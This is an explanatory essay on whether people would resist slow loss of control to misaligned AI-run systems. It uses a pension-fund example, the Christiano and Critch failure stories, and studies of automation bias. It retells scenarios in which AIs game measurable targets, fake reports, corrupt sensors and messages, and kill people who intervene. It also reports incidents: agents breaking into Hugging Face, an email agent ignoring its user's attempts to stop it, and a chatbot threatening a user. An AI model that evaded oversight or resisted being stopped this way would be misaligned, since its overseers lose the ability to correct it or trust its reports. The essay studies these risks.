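# Would people push back if AI-run systems went wrong?

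## What the question is and why it matters

Researchers who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) have described many ways people could lose control of it. In some accounts this takes days or weeks, and in others it takes years, while people still hold elections, own companies and read the news. Anyone who describes a slow loss of control needs to explain why nobody stopped it. How hard people would resist, and whether their resistance would work, is disputed, and a good part of the wider disagreement about AI risk depends on the answer.

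In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development, published an essay called *Takeover Not Required*. The essay describes two investment firms that use equally powerful AIs to choose trades. The cautious firm has a team work out why the AI recommends a trade before anyone acts on it. The other firm follows the recommendations blindly. Once such AIs reliably beat human traders, the second firm makes far more money, because it can place hundreds or thousands more trades a day.

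Going beyond the essay, suppose the blind firm manages pensions, and its AI has found ways to raise the balances on savers' statements while lowering what savers will be able to spend in old age. The gap between the two grows a little every year. Who would stop it? The savers see rising balances. The staff cannot explain the trades that their bonuses depend on. A regulator could step in but would want proof, which lies in millions of transactions that no person has read. Meanwhile, rival firms are copying the method.

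The pension manager is an AI-run system, meaning a company, agency, market, army or service in which AI makes most of the working decisions. It is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from what the people it should serve want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment more broadly, as behaviour that conflicts with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, depending on the context. Those groups can want different things, and the owners of the pension firm may have exactly the AI they hoped for. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) looks at misalignment in the larger systems that AI is part of, and notes that AI companies' goals can conflict with those of the communities they affect. When that happens, resistance has to come from people who never chose the system and may have no say in how it runs.

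A misaligned AI system can appear to work well. People can easily object to an obvious fault, such as the safety report's example of a chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, threaten and hack them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that people will rarely choose to deploy a system that is plainly failing to do what they want. The harder case is a system that proves extremely useful in testing and goes wrong later. Carlsmith compares it to a breed of laboratory chimpanzees, smarter than humans, that could design a vaccine in a pandemic or win a senate race for whoever used them. Some people would use the chimps even if they suspected them of wanting power for themselves, and candidates who refused to use them would lose to those who did.

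Pushback, or resistance, means any human effort to stop, repair, restrict or replace a system that is going wrong, from a saver's letter of complaint to a law or a shutdown. A warning shot is a harmful or alarming AI incident, short of catastrophe, that could prompt people to change course. Some writers define the term more strictly than others. In the forum discussion *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, one participant objected to a definition that requires the event to change the minds of half of all current sceptics, because even COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning about worse pandemics by that standard. Under the looser definition, warning shots have already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Warning shots* (2026), an essay in the newsletter The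 Real AI, counts the incident as one of the less harmful warning shots.

### Fast and slow scenarios

In a fast scenario, an AI gains decisive power so quickly that people have no time to respond. The AI is usually a superintelligence, far better than any human at every intellectual task, that emerges abruptly in a world much like the present one. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that humanity has in effect already lost once a rogue superintelligence exists, and that "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." A writer who holds this view must explain why someone built the AI and how it could seize power from a weak starting position, but doesn't need to predict what voters, regulators or soldiers would do next, because they would have no time to act.

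In a slow scenario, people lose control over years, while misaligned systems are openly in use. The systems do not need to seize power at the start because people give it to them. Incidents happen, engineers patch faults, and some experts object, but use of the systems keeps spreading. People have time to respond, so the scenario assumes that their response is ineffective. That assumption is about people and institutions at least as much as about machines. If it is implausible, so is the scenario, but if people usually respond badly to slow and profitable harms, the scenario needs few further assumptions.

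How well people respond also determines how capable an AI would have to be to overcome them. In *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026), Kendiukhov criticises most published stories about artificial superintelligence (ASI) for pitting a brilliant AI against a reasonably competent civilisation. Kendiukhov argues that a moderately superhuman AI might be enough if governments and companies ignore early deaths, or decline a safety technique because it adds 2% to costs. Optimists who expect vigorous and competent resistance can discount every slow scenario except those in which the AIs are strong enough to overcome it.

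The line between fast and slow scenarios is not sharp. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), one of the best-known slow stories, begins with a gradual loss of influence but allows for a sudden cascade of failures at the end. Policy might also slow down a fast scenario. Axios reported in *First look* (July 2026) that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, forcing more transparency from AI companies and spreading power across more companies and countries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that delay would give society more time to prepare and to solve the problems. Extra years help a lot only if people use them to correct course, so the expected level of pushback matters even to someone who thinks a fast scenario is the default.

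In the original version of *Some thoughts on risks from narrow, non-agentic AI* (2021), AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that we should expect a lot of pushback. Ngo's reasoning was that, by default, people will stop uses of technology that are bad for humanity. Ngo admitted that there are plenty of exceptions, but argued that a slow catastrophe would do unprecedented harm and so, all else equal, should attract unprecedented support for preventing it. In a reply to Ngo, Christiano thought it fairly likely that if a catastrophe does come, people will not have been organized enough even to put up a fight. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Christiano was considering only cases where a catastrophe has already happened, and those are the cases where one would expect resistance to have been weak.

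MIRI's essay argues that optimists wrongly assume people would stop AI because they could. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, for example, the US government briefly considered cutting all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Nobody doubted that the power could be cut, but critics objected that a blackout would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and the country ended up voluntarily dimming its lights for one minute. The essay concedes that the comparison is only partly fair, since a tribute gives people far less reason to accept a blackout than a threat to their lives does. *Warning shots* is optimistic because of that difference. It argues that AI could kill politicians along with everyone else, so they should treat it like a possible war once they understand the danger, and that governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before seeing one explode. It also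 reports that concern about AI has grown very fast since the start of 2026.

### Five conditions for successful pushback

"Would people push back?" combines several questions, which the pension case helps to separate. Enough people have to notice that something is wrong, which here means seeing that the balance on their statements no longer reflects the money they will have in retirement. They have to want a change, and savers who like their rising balances may not. They have to act together, since a single saver who leaves in protest gives up the higher balance and changes nothing at the firm. They have to persuade or pressure those who decide, whether that is the firm's board, a regulator or a legislature. And they must still have leverage, which means being able to withhold or enforce something that the system or its owners cannot do without. Savers have leverage if they are free to withdraw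 their money, but they have much less if every pension provider in their country runs on the same kind of AI.

Suppose that each of these five conditions has an 80% chance of being met, and that they are independent, so that knowing whether one holds reveals nothing about the others. The chance that all five hold is then

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33.

Pushback that looks likely to succeed at every stage would still fail overall about two times in three. With a 95% chance at each stage, it would succeed about 77% of the time. So two people who disagree only modestly about each stage can disagree widely about how probable the slow scenarios are.

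These figures are only illustrative. Nobody has measured the chance of meeting any of the five conditions, and 80% is simply a convenient number. The method also tends to make rescue look unlikely, because every condition added to the list lowers the product. Carlsmith multiplied rough subjective probabilities for six premises to reach a figure for the risk of catastrophe, and in that case the same bias makes catastrophe look unlikely.

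The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the five conditions are independent. One public disaster could make people notice a problem, want it fixed and find each other all at once. If the conditions always held or failed together, the chance of success would be 80%. Other links make one condition more likely to fail when another holds. The more a society relies on a system, the more people its faults will affect, but the harder it will be for those people to switch it off. In the extreme case, exactly one condition fails each time, and each fails 20% of the time, so pushback never succeeds. Five figures of 80% therefore allow any answer from 0 to 80%. The result of 33% still holds without independence if each figure is the chance of meeting a condition once the earlier ones are met, which is the more sensible way to read them. The question about leverage, for instance, becomes how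 much people will still have once they have noticed the problem, organised and won over a government.

People may get more than one chance to push back. According to MIRI's essay, optimists tend to say that humanity will keep AI out of crucial systems, or failing that, keep control of the AI in them, or remove AI that misbehaves, or as a last resort agree on something drastic, such as shutting down parts of the power grid. MIRI doubts each of these, but because they are fallbacks, one success might be enough. Three independent attempts with a 33% chance each would give about a 70% chance that at least one works. Real attempts would not be independent, though, because a later attempt faces a system on which more people depend, and quick repairs after the early incidents may have calmed the alarm needed to prompt it.

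### Amount, target and effect

A forecast of "strong pushback" can be about how many people resist and how hard, what they aim at, or what changes as a result. Arguments about AI often don't distinguish between these. Ngo's argument from unprecedented harm is about how much support there would be for prevention. Christiano's doubt is compatible with that argument, because it is about what people would aim at. He grants that there may be "significant populist pushes for reform" but expects that in general they will not be well directed.

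*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026), which favours an immediate halt to more general AI, gives an example of public anger missing its target. If armed robots suppressed a crowd in a wealthy democracy, the footage would shock people, but they might direct their anger at the robots' manufacturers and the police departments that deployed them, leaving the development of more advanced AI unaffected. Whether this counts as a miss depends on the danger one has in mind, since the police department is the right target for someone worried about police violence. The pension case is less ambiguous. Thousands of savers could protest against high management fees and win a cut while the AI kept trading exactly as before.

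Even well-aimed pressure can achieve little. Christiano supposes that some states may slow AI development and then fall behind the others economically and militarily. The same analysis of warning shots points to COVID-19, which by its figures caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths. Few events have held so much public attention, yet governments have since done surprisingly little to protect people from the next pandemic, such as stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring wastewater and cleaning the air in buildings. A warning can even speed up AI development. *Will there be warning shots?* imagines a terrorist using AI to make a bioweapon, after which AI companies insist that they must rush to build a better AI to defend against pandemics.

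But sometimes very little resistance is enough. Kendiukhov recounts how the director of alignment at Meta's Superintelligence Labs connected an AI agent to her own email account. The agent began deleting messages and ignored her attempts to stop it, until she ran to her computer and halted it by hand. She could stop it alone because she saw the fault at once and could reach the machine. An official with the power to suspend the pension firm's licence would be in a similar position, and could do more in a morning than a mass protest by savers. Kendiukhov worries most about a scenario in which those who care about the danger have no institutional power, while those with power are busy, have heard from interested parties that the concern is overblown, or are helping the AI themselves.

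## How AI failure stories explain weak resistance

Three well-known stories of a slow loss of control, published between 2019 and 2021, give different reasons why nobody stopped it. They differ in how hard people try to fix things and in which of the five conditions for pushback fails.

These stories were not written as forecasts. Paul Christiano, who wrote two of the three, says in *What failure looks like* that any precise vision of catastrophe is bound to be very unlikely. In the discussion below the post, he added that in his median outcome, people make AI do what they intend well enough to avoid catastrophe. The stories are useful because they show what one has to assume for resistance to be weak, so readers can judge whether those assumptions are reasonable.

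### Targets that drift away from what people want

Part one of *What failure looks like* starts from how machine learning works. A program tries many strategies and does more of whatever scores well. This works well for goals that someone can measure quickly, but poorly for goals that are hard to measure. Christiano contrasts reducing reported crime with preventing crime, and increasing people's wealth on paper with increasing their real control over resources. The pension firm's AI has done well at the easier goal of increasing wealth on paper.

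At first, improving the measure also advances the goal. A police force can reduce complaints by catching burglars. As its AI improves, hiding the force's failures and discouraging people from complaining turn out to work even better. Companies move from serving customers to manipulating them and capturing regulators. Investors who want to use their profits to change the world end up with advisers who persuade them that they have done so.

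People notice when some measures go wrong, improve them and ban the worst abuses. But the economy becomes too complex for people to work out the repairs themselves, so they hand that job to AI as well, and the repair systems also optimize for something easy to measure. Eventually a large reform has to overcome resistance from millions of systems whose targets it would disturb.

In this story, resistance fails mainly because people never agree that anything has gone wrong. Many vaguely sense a problem, but incomes do rise for a while, and educated people have respectable arguments on both sides. Corporate lobbying and corrupt officials existed long before AI, and it isn't obvious that the AI systems' purposes are worse than those of the shareholders or officials they replaced. The drift also damages the means of resistance. People normally correct institutions through complaints, votes and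 shareholdings, but these gradually stop showing anyone what is happening.

A commenter on *What failure looks like* asked why AI should make the pursuit of measurable targets so much worse, since organisations have always chased them. Christiano replied that much of machine learning consists of trying things and repeating what works, so it is especially good at goals that are easy to measure. He did not think this had to be true of all AI. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, doubted that the halfway state would last. If people have fairly well aligned AI, meaning AI that mostly pursues what they want, Shulman expects them to use it at once to build better aligned AI and to undo harms such as Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. If they have lost the power to undo such harms, he expects them to go on to lose nearly everything.

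Shulman's optimism has some precedent. YouTube's recommendation system started out maximising clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from what users said about the videos. But YouTube's engineers knew that clicks were a bad measure and had a better one available, while people in Christiano's story have neither advantage.

### Repairs that leave the worst problem hidden

In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), Christiano imagines a society that responds much more vigorously. "Outer" means that the fault lies in the goals people train the AI to pursue, rather than in an unrelated goal it picks up during training.

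AI runs the factories, warehouses and shipping, chooses investments and designs drones for the army. Humans can no longer follow the reasoning behind a factory design or a trade, so they judge by results. Some of the early results are bad. An AI financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. An AI-run factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter when it had no revenue. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy take a city because they can corrupt the messages coming out of it and make everything look fine.

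People fix all of these problems. They penalise an AI when a fraud comes to light later, so that it learns to avoid anything that will look like fraud in hindsight. They watch cities by satellite as well as by radar, audit the auditors, and install so many cameras that corrupting one achieves nothing. When drones become able to steal, kidnap and extort without being traced, governments bring in rules that make attacks traceable. Countries sign treaties against the worst offences. The measures work by every test people can apply, because the cities are safe and nobody is dying.

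People notice problems, want them fixed and get governments to act, but they still lose. One reason is that they never shut down the automated economy, although for a while they understand enough to do so and let experts examine it. A country that did this alone would become militarily irrelevant, and its own AI can produce good forecasts of what would happen if it stopped and China did not. Governments readily accept safety rules that don't reduce competitiveness, and they can tell in advance which ones would. People are frightened, but they are also getting beautiful new homes and excellent products.

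The other reason is that warnings lose their meaning. At first, watchdog systems can explain why some development is dangerous, and people act on the warnings. As the world gets harder to understand, nobody can tell a real danger from an invented one, and people stop reacting, as they would to a smoke detector that goes off whenever someone makes toast. Some AI auditors always report that all is well, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but cannot demonstrate it in terms a human would follow. Inspectors who take a factory apart find huge numbers of machines whose purpose they cannot work out.

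In the end, AI systems take over the sensors, so every report stays good whatever happens, and they stop or kill the people who try to intervene. Experts are not surprised by then, but they had been unable to build better sensors.

A reader asked Christiano why one of the many inspection systems wouldn't expose the plan and collect the reward. He replied that if humans could follow the evidence, they would already have trained AI to present it to them. The story therefore depends on plans that look harmless to people even after someone has pointed out every catch. Christiano acknowledged that this made the story more pessimistic than his usual expectations.

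He says that in *Another (outer) alignment failure story* society handles AI more competently than he expects, but the alignment problem is somewhat harder and the outcome worse. He guesses that the story is around the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. It therefore shows that a vigorous response might not be enough if the technical problem is hard. It does not show that a vigorous response is likely, or that one would fail if the problem were easier.

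Christiano thought that a real society might be far less united, with people yelling at each other while AI commits widespread fraud and theft, until the means of correcting such problems break down. *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), a personal essay by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a similar change of mind, from treating something like Christiano's 2019 story as the default way for AI to go wrong to increasingly expecting chaos. Early chaos would give people plenty of visible harm to be angry about, but it would also weaken the courts and regulators they need to push back.

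Speed also matters a great deal. In Christiano's story, the world goes from "kind of weird" to unrecognisable in about three years, which felt a bit fast to him. He guessed the change would take between three and thirty years, and thought the story would be much less frightening at the slow end, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems.

### Competition that nobody can leave

The AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story called the Production Web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Technology companies sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so nearly all companies adopt it. This is competitive pressure, the incentive to keep using a risky system because stopping would help rivals who keep using theirs. The most automated companies trade mainly with each other because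 they negotiate faster. After a few years, they can run without human workers or suppliers.

The companies sell people a great many cheap goods. Regulators try to find out how, but the companies no longer use human currencies, so they leave no paper trail. Courts are little help because, under American competition law, they mostly consider whether a company's conduct has hurt consumers, and these consumers have never been able to buy so much for so little money. The companies' boards are worried and overwhelmed, and cannot tell whether the companies are serving humanity or just appeasing it.

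In one version, governments do better and demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend and how it benefits society. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. The stricter countries follow them or fall behind. People appeal to their governments to shut the companies down, but they cannot do so without a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them. In the end humanity knows with "collective certainty" that the companies' goals conflict with its survival. By then the facilities are well defended and supply people's basic needs. The companies then use up farmland, drinking water and eventually oxygen.

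People in this story notice the danger and want it to stop, so resistance fails at the later stages, when governments have to act and people need leverage. To show how little the details matter, Critch varies whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether banks adapt or disappear, and the outcome stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which continues no matter which people or machines carry out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up, so it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one member away. Likewise, a campaign that shut down one reckless company would leave its rivals to take over its customers.

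Christiano agrees that after some point people cannot take back what they have delegated. In a podcast interview, Filan and Christiano (2021) discussed a world that has handed its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. Christiano thought people would then have no other way to get the work done, and that the AI workforce could clearly stop them if they tried to reverse course. In his view, almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would be an AI that did not want the change undone. In 2025 Jan Kulveit and colleagues used the term "gradual disempowerment" for a related process, in which people lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing their work and consent.

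In Critch's version with stricter regulators, the weakest step may be that looser rules in some countries lead to looser rules everywhere. A country with a large market can keep out companies that don't comply with its rules, and a government that expects its own citizens to die has a stronger motive to do so than one protecting tax revenue.

### The three stories side by side

| | *What failure looks like*, part one | *Another (outer) alignment failure story* | Production Web, in Critch |
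|---|---|---|---|
| Visible disasters | Few. People argue about whether things are going badly. | Small ones early on, such as frauds and a failed war game. Then none until the end. | Clear loss of control, then shortages of things people need to live. |
| Competitive pressure | Strong. States that slow down fall behind. | Strong against stopping alone, but it leaves room for safety measures that cost little. | Very strong. Companies and countries that hold back lose out. |
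| Repairs attempted | Better measures and ad hoc restrictions, until the work is too complex for people. | Extensive: audits, sensors, regulations and treaties. | Few. Some governments demand reports. |
| Why nobody stops | No agreement that anything is wrong, and reform is badly aimed. | Stopping alone means military irrelevance, and people can no longer tell real warnings from false ones. | Shutting down means civil war, because people depend on the companies. |

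The table shows a trade-off between the assumptions. Modest competitive pressure is enough to explain why people carry on if AI does little visible harm, but the pressure has to be extreme if they can see that they are losing control, as in the Production Web. Similarly, the harder people work at repairs, the harder the technical problem must be for the repairs to fail. The strongest objection to the 2019 story is therefore that people would recognise slow harm, and the strongest objection to the Production Web is that governments would make large sacrifices to survive.

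### Would an aligned AI warn its board?

Christiano did not find Critch's Production Web story convincing, and the two argued about it at length after it appeared. Christiano asked why an automated chief executive that was aligned with its board would not tell the directors where things were heading. He argued that even if no single company could change course, an aligned one should welcome human help to avoid a disaster that would kill its own shareholders.

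Critch replied that the board would already have given up the meetings where such a conversation could happen. At first the automated executive checks in regularly, and the directors correct it. When they see that these check-ins slow the company down, they tell it to stop checking in. They might do this even after it warns them that its decisions will match their wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, and Critch pointed to antitrust law as one obstacle.

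Christiano answered that this executive is simply misaligned, because it keeps the directors happy from day to day while drifting away from what they really want. He considers this a central example of what alignment research is trying to prevent. The two disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree, which boards can trade away a little at a time, while Christiano would not call a system aligned if it takes its owners' property and won't return it on request.

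They also disagreed about how much a company or country loses by looking after people. Christiano thought it was very little, and gave a rough example. Suppose that on average people reinvest 99% of their income, while one group reinvests only 95% and spends the rest on living well. Christiano estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the group's share of it would have fallen by about half. The simplest growth model, in which wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, gives an even smaller loss. The group would keep

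10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

of its original share, so it would lose about a third while becoming thousands of times richer. Critch's concern was about an earlier period, when small advantages could decide who sets the direction. He imagined a business culture that cares only about efficiency growing up inside a country, too gradually to alarm its leaders. The country pulls ahead, its rivals copy the culture to keep up, and by then no leader is strong enough to suppress it.

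Christiano's position assumes that an aligned AI will volunteer bad news, that people can hear it without losing much speed, and that they can then act on it. Critch's assumes that adequate oversight slows a company enough for a rival without it to win, and that boards cannot agree among themselves to keep it. Which assumptions are more plausible depends largely on what kind of check-in would catch the drift. If directors could catch it by reading a monthly summary, oversight would barely slow the company, and no board would need to abandon it. If they had to understand every deal before it went ahead, the company would lose most of the benefit of automation.

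The answer matters because an AI that tells the truth would greatly help anyone who wanted to resist. Shulman, who also joined this argument, thought that such advisers would warn governments as well as boards, and that governments would listen. The leading powers already regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than extinction. There are few enough of them to bargain with each other, and they are strong enough to accept large losses and still stay ahead of everyone else. Shulman granted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with honest advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't. Critch was less confident. In 2021 he put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology this century until humanity dies out.

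Critch's account of the boards has one advantage over Shulman's reply because it doesn't require anyone to be ignorant. The directors hear the warning and decide to go on. Shulman's reply depends on governments deciding differently, even though they also have rivals. They might, because a government can force every company in its territory to slow down at once, while a board can slow down only its own.

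### Expectations about society as a whole

Richard Ngo reasoned from how societies usually treat dangerous technology, rather than from a story, and argued that unprecedented harm should bring unprecedented support for preventing it. This is a serious objection to the Production Web, in which people know they face death. It is weaker when the harm becomes unprecedented only at the end, because support depends on the harm people have recognised so far. In both of Christiano's stories, the recognised harm stays small until very late.

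Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other researchers, doubted that people were on track to give up on language models even if one openly threatened a user. In his example, a model that expects a bad rating tells the user that it knows where their family lives and can kill them. He said he would love it if people stopped then. He expected that it would take "pretty crazy demonstrations", but hoped that milder evidence would be enough. The threatening chatbot in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came close to this example, and companies carried on building chatbots. Hardly anyone believed that the chatbot could carry out its threats, though, so the case is weak evidence of how people would respond to an actual death and isn't much of a test of Ngo's argument.

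Joe Carlsmith's comparison with climate change is less encouraging. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. Governments began discussing the problem at the highest levels in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus began to form in the 1980s. More than thirty years after that, emissions were still causing escalating harm. Carlsmith attributes this to the number of different actors involved, some of whom deny the problem, and to the fact that those who cause the damage do not bear most of it. He notes that harm from AI could be more immediate, more direct and easier to trace to its source. He also finds it plausible that AI failures will become steadily more serious and that people will still manage to contain and correct them. He concludes only that warnings are sometimes not enough.

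The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject an earlier step in the stories. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish inventing AI methods from adopting them, and argue that adoption is limited by how fast people, organisations and laws can change. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electricity until they had redesigned their buildings and working methods around it, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, because of regulation and because companies have to show that a system is reliable before anyone trusts it with more. They also doubt that competition always rewards recklessness, arguing that self-driving car makers with a poor attitude to safety have tended to fall behind careful ones.

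If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the Production Web never starts, because a company that handed everything to untested software would be more likely to fail than to take over its industry. Institutions would have decades to learn from small accidents. Christiano agrees that a slower transition would be much safer, so a large part of this disagreement is about speed. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strongest for AI that drives cars or treats patients, where regulators can withhold permission and an injured person knows that something went wrong, and weaker for software that a company can adopt overnight without asking anyone. It also applies poorly to the pension savers' fund, which would pass every early test of reliability and attract customers by doing so.

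### When the nuclear or the climate comparison fits

Optimists can point out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, although several have had the opportunity and, at times, a military reason. But countries kept burning coal and oil long after they had good evidence of the harm, which supports a more pessimistic view. In both cases, people dealt with a dangerous and useful technology over decades, and a given AI danger could resemble either.

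The nuclear comparison fits best if people have already seen a smaller version of the disaster, as they did at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The harm must follow quickly from the decision that causes it, and the people making that decision must expect to suffer from it themselves and be confident beforehand that it would be catastrophic. It also helps if only a few governments have to agree. An AI that controlled missiles and had already fired one by mistake would meet most of these conditions.

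Even then, the comparison supports only a narrower claim than Ngo's. Governments refrained from using nuclear weapons but kept building thousands of them. Nuclear weapons can deter enemies without being used, but an AI system has to be running to earn money or win battles. Its owners would therefore give up more by not using it than governments have by not using nuclear weapons.

The climate comparison fits if the profits come years before the damage and most of the damage falls on other people. It fits even better if experts take a long time to agree on the cause and thousands of separate companies would each have to give something up. Public anger can partly offset these obstacles, and AI might provoke it for other reasons, such as unemployment, before any loss of control becomes obvious. That anger may or may not lead to measures that also deal with the slower danger.

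A society that faces both immediate and gradual dangers may well deal with only the immediate ones. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, people solve the problem of drones that kidnap people because the victims are visible and the threat is immediate. They fail to stop the slow loss of any independent way to check what the machines are doing, which has no victims until the end. The same could happen with pensions. If a pension firm's AI emptied savers' accounts overnight, police would investigate the firm the next day, and other firms would face new rules within months. An AI that cost savers a little more of their retirement money each year could carry on for decades under those new rules.

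## Whether people can tell that something is wrong

Pension savers who lose a little each year have to work out for themselves that something is wrong, usually from information that somebody else gives them. This is hard for four reasons: the results look good on the measures people watch, the system produces the records they would use to judge it, few people understand its work, and people who hear frequent false alarms learn to ignore true ones.

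The savers see their balances rise. A good record also makes people check less. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people let more machine errors through when the machine was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A system that works well for years and then goes wrong may therefore get less scrutiny than one that was always a little unreliable.

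The pension firm's AI also calculates the balances and writes the statements, much as the factory in Christiano's story reported an excellent quarter without any revenue. A saver who complains has little other evidence, and English courts for years presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone showed otherwise. Records can also mislead by leaving things out. Researchers call it an error of omission when someone does nothing because the machine raised no alarm, and an error of commission when someone acts on its bad advice. Reducing one can increase the other. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians who saw every AI prediction with clinicians whose AI withheld some. Withholding some predictions did less harm overall than showing them all, but clinicians missed more real problems.

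The firm's staff cannot easily check the trades. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. The review also found that explanations from the AI do not consistently help and can even increase trust in wrong recommendations. A fluent explanation of a trade might therefore reassure the staff even if the trade was bad.

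### Why people ignore true alarms

Suppose a government uses an AI watchdog to look for dangerous factories. Of 10,000 factories, 10 are dangerous. The watchdog catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

True alarms: 0.90 × 10 = 9

False alarms: 0.05 × 9,990 ≈ 500

Share of alarms that are true: 9 / 509 ≈ 1.8%

An inspector would visit about 55 harmless factories for every dangerous one, and would have roughly a 40% chance of finding no dangerous ones in the first 50 visits. Many people would stop taking the alarms seriously well before the 50th visit.

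Yet this is quite a good watchdog. A factory that sets off an alarm is almost 18 times as likely to be dangerous as the average factory (1.8% rather than 0.1%), and the government has 509 factories to inspect instead of 10,000. If one visit were enough to tell whether a factory is dangerous, inspectors could visit all 509 and find nine of the ten dangerous ones. False alarms do the most damage when each check is expensive, or when inspectors can look at a factory and still not know whether it is dangerous. Christiano's story assumes that checks are inconclusive in this way, which is why people in it come to ignore their watchdogs.

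A second watchdog would help if it was equally accurate and its mistakes were independent of the first one's. The two would agree in flagging about 8 dangerous factories and 25 harmless ones, so about a quarter of the factories they both flagged would be dangerous. Two watchdogs built on the same AI model would probably share many of their mistakes, so adding the second would help much less.

The result also depends on how common the danger is. If 1,000 of the 10,000 factories were dangerous, the same watchdog would raise 900 true warnings and 450 false ones, so two thirds of its warnings would be right. Warnings are therefore least believable early on, when few systems have gone wrong and repairs would be cheapest.

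### Professionals who receive wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can plant an error in the AI's advice and see whether doctors catch it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians were given unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six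 cases. Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice.

Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss in those cases may have been about 28 points. But the trial had no group working without AI. Some physicians may have dropped a correct answer because of the AI, while others may have missed the help that good advice would have given them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, did include unassisted doctors. Physicians settled on the AI's wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations with the AI (57%) and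 reached the same wrong diagnosis in 19 of 47 without it (40%). The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

An earlier mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*, found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The experiment resembles a slow failure because errors followed a period of good service. The effect would probably be smaller in a hospital, though, because nearly a third of the later suggestions in the experiment were wrong and no real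 patient depended on the answer.

*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) found that misleading advice reduced accuracy less among professionals than among non-experts. Accuracy fell from 51.0% to 43.9% for professionals in a dermatology task, and from 51.2% to 34.0% for non-experts in an art task. In a separate task, participants chose moves with an AI's help, and the researchers made the AI worse partway through. Performance dropped sharply, then only partly recovered. This task resembles the pension case more closely than a test with a single planted error does, because participants had to notice that a system they were already using had changed.

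Some of the evidence is more reassuring. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by hurrying. When experts did something close to their own job, the evidence for the bias was weak or absent. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people reviewing court claims that the defendant had not answered caught most of the AI's mistakes, and its good advice helped them more than its bad advice hurt them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors were copying the AI's assessments into their notes.

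On this evidence, professionals catch many wrong outputs when they know the work and have a reason to care, but they still miss enough to make a "human in the loop" an unreliable safeguard. The pension firm's staff are in a worse position than any of these doctors, because they don't know how to check a trade even when they suspect it is wrong.

### Whether training and warnings help

The physicians in Pakistan did badly with flawed advice despite their 20-hour course. The trial had no untrained group to compare them with, so it is unclear whether they would have done worse without the course.

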